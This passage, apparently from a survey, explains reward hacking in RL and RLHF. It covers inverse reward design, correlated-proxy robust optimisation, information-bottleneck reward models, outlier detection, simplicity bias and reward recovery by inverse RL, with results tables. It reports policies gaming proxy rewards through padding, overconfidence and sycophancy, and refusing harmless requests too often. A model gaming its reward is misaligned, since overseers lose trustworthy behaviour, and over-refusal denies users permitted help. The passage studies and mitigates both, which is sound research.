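where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Combining this with a prior gives a probability distribution over true rewards.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The training environment has no lava, so the designer doesn't include it in the reward. A robot that simply optimises this reward drives across lava to reach the target. A robot that uses inverse reward design also gives some probability to rewards that penalise lava, because they would have produced the same behaviour in training. It therefore remains uncertain about lava, and goes around it if it plans cautiously.

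The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because it has to compare the proxy with every other reward the designer could have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. One approximation runs the proxy in the training environment, treats the result as β expert demonstrations, and applies maximum-entropy IRL. The robot is then as uncertain about the reward as any other observer of that behaviour, but it keeps the whole range of possible rewards instead of choosing the simplest.

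A robot that maximises expected return can take a risky route even when it is uncertain about the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a grid where the robot knows every reward except that of one tile on a shortcut to the goal. Under the average of the inferred rewards, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the way around 5.2, so the robot takes the shortcut. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, and a robot that plans this way goes around. The same caution would also keep a robot off unfamiliar ground that is safe, so the designer has to decide how much useful behaviour to give up.

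More recent work combines this kind of caution with correlated proxies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They show that the worst-case gain over the base policy is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The new formula never gives a lower value than the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, but the two are positive for exactly the same policies. It therefore doesn't enlarge the set of policies that are certain to be improvements, though it can favour a different one among them. In experiments that included the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, policies trained with the new formula had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method, and similar true returns.

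Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best against the worst reward of that form, but lost much of its advantage when the test rewards used features that were missing in training. Another weakness is that there is no principled way to set r when the true reward is unknown. They searched over several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that the repaired reward is not hackable in the sense defined by Laidlaw and colleagues. A repaired reward may still misrank some policies, because that definition requires only that the policy found by optimising it does no worse than the base policy.

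## Do simplicity penalties reduce reward hacking in trained models?

The training methods in the previous section take a proxy reward as given and limit how far a policy can move while pursuing it. Developers of language models can also try to learn a better proxy, for example by penalising its complexity. This has reduced reward hacking in experiments, but some researchers argue that hacking happens because the proxy is too simple. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on what it removes from the proxy.

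### Learning a reward from comparisons

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. RLHF starts from a model fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, to predict which of two responses to a prompt people prefer. They usually assume the earlier model of noisy comparisons at temperature 1, which can be written as

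P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the fine-tuned model, and the KL divergence measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). With β = 0.5, if two responses are equally likely under π₀ and one scores 1 more, the best policy makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review this kind of training as a form of IRL, since developers infer a reward from human data before optimising it.

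Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that in this one-step setting, potential shaping is harmless because it only adds the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. Correlated features cause more trouble. If the better answers in the data are also longer, a reward for quality and one for length both predict people's choices, but a policy can raise the length reward by padding its answers.

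### An information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such irrelevant features by limiting what the reward model can use. Their model has two parts. An encoder turns a response X into a list of numbers S with some random noise, and a second network computes the reward from S alone. With Y for people's choice between two responses, the aim is to maximise

I(S; Y) − λ I(X; S | Y)

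The first term is the mutual information between S and Y, which measures how much S reveals about people's choices. The second is the information S retains about the responses beyond what it reveals about those choices.

Neither term is easy to compute, so training uses a substitute. For a chosen response x₁ and a rejected response x₂, it maximises

log σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) − λ(K₁ + K₂)

where K₁ and K₂ are the KL divergences between each response's distribution of S and a fixed standard Gaussian. An encoder that ignores the response can match the Gaussian exactly and pay no penalty. If S is a single number with variance 1, shifting its average by 1 for some response costs 0.5, and shifting it by 2 costs 2.

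This substitute penalises all information about the response, including information that predicts people's choices. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty. The penalty tends to remove quirks of wording unrelated to people's choices. But if people chose the longer answer more often, length predicts their choices, and the penalty alone may not remove it.

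Miao and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation that used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the true reward. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the true reward rose and then fell during training while the proxy reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

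*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the responses of policies trained with different reward models. The table shows how often InfoRM's policy won and lost against a policy trained with a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The rest were ties.

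| Language model | Helpfulness, no KL penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty | Harmlessness, no KL penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5% to 13.9% | 64.4% to 9.9% | 63.6% to 7.6% | 34.9% to 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% to 8.6% | 70.5% to 9.1% | 68.6% to 9.5% | 37.6% to 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% to 13.4% | 62.1% to 14.7% | 69.7% to 5.9% | 29.7% to 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5% to 20.1% | 63.1% to 12.1% | 69.2% to 6.5% | 25.1% to 27.3% |

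InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model when neither policy had a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, however, a standard reward model with a KL penalty did slightly better than InfoRM for two of the four language models. InfoRM's policies also got worse on these prompts late in training, which the researchers attribute to remaining reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the responses throughout, so the results would not reveal a fault that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

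The reward models' accuracy is further evidence that the bottleneck removes features specific to the training data. For Llama2-7B, accuracy on comparisons like those in training barely changed, from 73.6% to 73.7% on helpfulness. On RewardBench, a test with different data, it rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was smaller, from 77.3% to 78.5%.

### Detecting hacking in the compressed space

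The reward depends on a response only through S, so a policy cannot raise its reward without changing S. Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses had unusual values of S, and they measured how unusual with the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of S for responses from the fine-tuned model. This distance takes account of how features usually vary together. Suppose S has two features, length and detail, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A response one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of about 1. A response that is equally long but one standard deviation below average in detail has a D² of 20.

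If the ordinary values of S are roughly Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance of at least D. With two features, the 1% threshold for D² is 9.2, so the long response with little detail is an outlier. The researchers used the share of responses beyond the 1% threshold as a warning sign during training. With the standard reward model, this share started low and then rose sharply. They also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward to discourage the policy from producing outliers. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with this penalty won more often than it lost against the standard model with a KL penalty, for all four language models.

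The link between outliers and hacking held across 15 datasets, but GPT-4 identified the hacked responses using a list of known faults, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The extra penalty might miss unfamiliar kinds of hacking that stay within the usual range of S, and it might also discourage good responses of a new kind that fall outside that range.

### When compression creates shortcuts

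The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces hacking to a different kind of compression. People care about many features of a response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety, and training compresses them all into one score. Very different responses can then score the same, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one reach the same answer. The features that remain in the score, which the survey calls "survivor features", tend to be easy to measure, such as length or a deferential tone. Strong optimisation raises them because that is easier than doing the task well. The survey uses this hypothesis to organise earlier findings and does not test it.

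InfoRM's results are compatible with this view. InfoRM makes the reward less overspecified, while the survey describes underspecified rewards. Like a preference for few features, the same penalty can remove both noise and something people care about.

A preference for simplicity can also come from training itself, without an explicit penalty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, study language models rewarded only for correct final answers. They assume that a shortcut S predicts the reward so well in training that the real reasoning C adds nothing, and that S is much easier to learn than C. They conclude that training will favour a model that represents S and ignores C. If the shortcut works on a share η of new problems and causes an average loss of at least δ on the rest, the overall loss is at least

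(1 − η)δ

More training data of the same kind doesn't lower this limit, which is a loss of 0.1 when η = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. The bound applies only under the assumption that the model already relies on the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues tested models on 472 mathematics problems and on versions with changed rules. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They compared rewards for the final answer with rewards for each step.

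| Model | Reward for | Accuracy, usual rules | Accuracy, changed rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

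Rewarding each step narrowed the gap in every model by making the reward more detailed. With rewards for final answers only, the larger Qwen model had a wider gap than the smaller one. The results show that step-by-step rewards help more with changed rules. But the shortcut in this test was the usual order of operations, which the models had learned before reinforcement learning began, so the results don't show that rewards for final answers created it.

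### How the amount of data changes the effect

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a preference for simplicity favours a shortcut and when it prevents one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, which has two parts:

total length = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example due to the model's prediction errors. Since L is fixed for a given model and ND grows with N, a learner switches to a more complex model once there are enough data for its lower D to outweigh its higher L.

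Suppose a learner chooses whichever of three models has the smallest total of bits to describe the model and extra bits to encode the examples. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example. A robust model that uses only the relevant features takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per example. A complex model that also uses quirks of the training environments takes 5,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The robust model's total falls below the shortcut's after (1,000 − 100)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2,250 examples, and the complex model's total falls below the robust model's after (5,000 − 1,000)/0.1 = 40,000. The learner chooses the robust model between those two points. If the complex model took only 1,200 bits to describe, the robust model would never have the smallest total.

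If a developer triples the simplicity penalty in the same calculation, the limits move to 6,750 and 120,000 examples. The stronger penalty helps with 50,000 examples, because the learner switches from the complex model to the robust one, but it does harm with 5,000, because the learner switches from the robust model to the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while a watermark in the last column of pixels was more predictive but required memorising many patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed which features they used, as the theory predicted.

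This account does not directly predict InfoRM's behaviour, because the two measure simplicity differently. The rule "longer is better" has a very short description, so a preference for short descriptions favours it. InfoRM instead penalises how much information S contains about each response, so recording the exact length of every response could incur a large penalty.

A bias towards simplicity does not suit every task either. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed networks' bias towards simple functions by learning new activation functions, the non-linear steps inside a network. The usual activation functions were already close to the best for classifying images. For tables of data and for predicting numerical values, activation functions that encouraged more complex solutions did better. They did not test reward modelling.

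### Larger reward models

Early experiments found that larger reward models were safer than smaller ones, which suggests that limiting complexity is not enough to prevent reward hacking. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy and then declined. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxies led to higher true rewards, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of comparison data but found no pattern as clear, so their results don't show how much data a reward model would need to switch from a shortcut to a better feature.

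More recent tests show that a reward model's size alone does not reliably predict how well it distinguishes good responses from hacked ones. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good and hacked responses. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. In the "hedge stripping" category, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. The models came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the results. The test also used fixed responses, while Gao and colleagues trained policies against each proxy.

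Making the policy larger doesn't eliminate reward hacking either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, larger policies hacked less. But a policy with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with clean data and a reward that accounted for the correct answer. The paper concludes that larger models and better rewards work best together.

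### Longer answers and what replaces them

Answer length is a useful test of whether a penalty removes the right information. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, although the training data contained no explicit preference for longer answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) found a correlation of 0.488 on a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted. Its own method reduced this correlation without anyone labelling length as a bias. InfoRM also led to much shorter answers than a standard reward model did.

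Other methods separate features that affect quality from those that merely accompany it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that this makes rewards less sensitive to length and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. But according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), many earlier methods address one known bias at a time. Averaging several reward models doesn't eliminate hacking, because the models often make the same mistakes.

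An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows how correcting one bias can worsen another. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the reward

r(x) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

where a token is a word or part of a word. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. When length no longer paid, training apparently found another feature that the reward model favoured.

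### Recovering the rewards implicit in language models

Researchers can also use IRL to infer what reward a trained language model seems to pursue. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that even fine-tuning on example responses is equivalent to a form of IRL if each token counts as an action. The logarithm of a token's probability is then the reward plus a potential-shaping term. The shaping term creates the same ambiguity as in earlier sections, and *Beyond Imitation* resolves it by choosing a baseline.

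Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity with stricter constraints. They trained language models with up to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text. For each prompt, they paired a response from the original model with one from the trained model. A recovered reward should score the trained model's response higher. Their method gives extra weight to failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. In one version, the reward must separate the responses in these pairs by a larger margin.

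Requiring larger margins between paired responses provably shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But doubling a reward doubles every margin, so any reward that separates all the pairs by a positive margin will meet the stricter requirement once it is scaled up enough. The requirement therefore doesn't rule out any ranking of responses unless something also limits the reward's size. One version of the method also uses labels that show whether each response is toxic, which add new information.

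The next table compares the recovered rewards with the true one, a toxicity classifier. The F1 score measures how well the recovered rewards classify responses, and higher is better. The STARC distance runs from 0 to 2 here, and lower is better.

| Method | F1 score | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum-margin, failures found from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
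| Maximum-entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum-margin, failures found from margins | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures found from margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The versions that found failures without labels classified best but were furthest from the true reward, while the versions with labels were closest to it. (The paper's text wrongly credits one of the versions without labels with the smallest distance.) When the researchers used recovered rewards to retrain a model, its toxicity rate was about 6% with the new method, 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. The recovered reward was thus useful for this task, but better classification did not mean the method had identified the reward more accurately.

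Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, accept that many rewards fit and aim for one that explains how reinforcement learning changed the model. With π₀ for the original policy and π_E for the trained one, the formula for the best policy rearranges to

R(x, y) = β log(π_E(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt x

To estimate this, they train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four from the original model. The unknown constant cancels because all five responses are to the same prompt.

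They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward becomes a sum of contributions from these features, so they use sparsity here to explain a reward they have already inferred. To find the features behind hacking, they compare each feature's contribution on known hacked responses with its usual contribution, and flag features more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, the method would flag a feature that adds 0.9 on hacked responses but usually adds 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, because 0.9 is three standard deviations above normal.

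In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the inferred rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original trained policies, close to the 50% expected of identical ones. Using the flagged features to compare a hacked response with a normal one correctly identified the hacked response 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for simpler methods.

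Beigi and colleagues then retrained the policies with four versions of their method. The table includes the version that subtracts the flagged features' contribution from the rest of the reward. If a response scores 5 and flagged features account for 2 of that, this version can lower the score to 3 − 2 = 1. The first two columns of results come from a simulation with a known true reward, and the last two come from tests of excessive caution.

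| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, penalising flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The comparison favours IR³, which had labelled examples of the kinds of hacking in the tests. It needs about 100 to 500 such examples, so it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. The labels are essential because the inferred reward reproduces the proxy, including its faults. As with the smoker in an earlier section, behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of the reward people would endorse.

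### Telling a helpful penalty from a harmful one

Researchers often judge a reward model by its scores on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure based only on such a set can show whether a penalty removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or lowered the true reward, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. Suppose no response in the set contains the phrase "I am absolutely certain". Two reward models can give the same score to every response in the set even though one of them gives a large bonus for that phrase. The difference appears only when a policy trained on that model starts using the phrase.

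They also prove that evaluators can distinguish these outcomes by examining responses from policies optimised with and without the penalty, and by measuring features besides the one it targets. A successful penalty raises the true reward without changing other irrelevant features. In the length experiment, checking length alone would have suggested success, but measurements of confidence and factual accuracy showed that the penalty did harm. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to establish success. They recommend testing a penalty with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

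Evaluators can track only the features they think of, so they also need a measure of quality that does not depend on the reward model, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. The calculation with three models is a reason to repeat the test with different dataset sizes and penalty strengths, because a penalty that removes noise from a large dataset can favour a shortcut in a small one.
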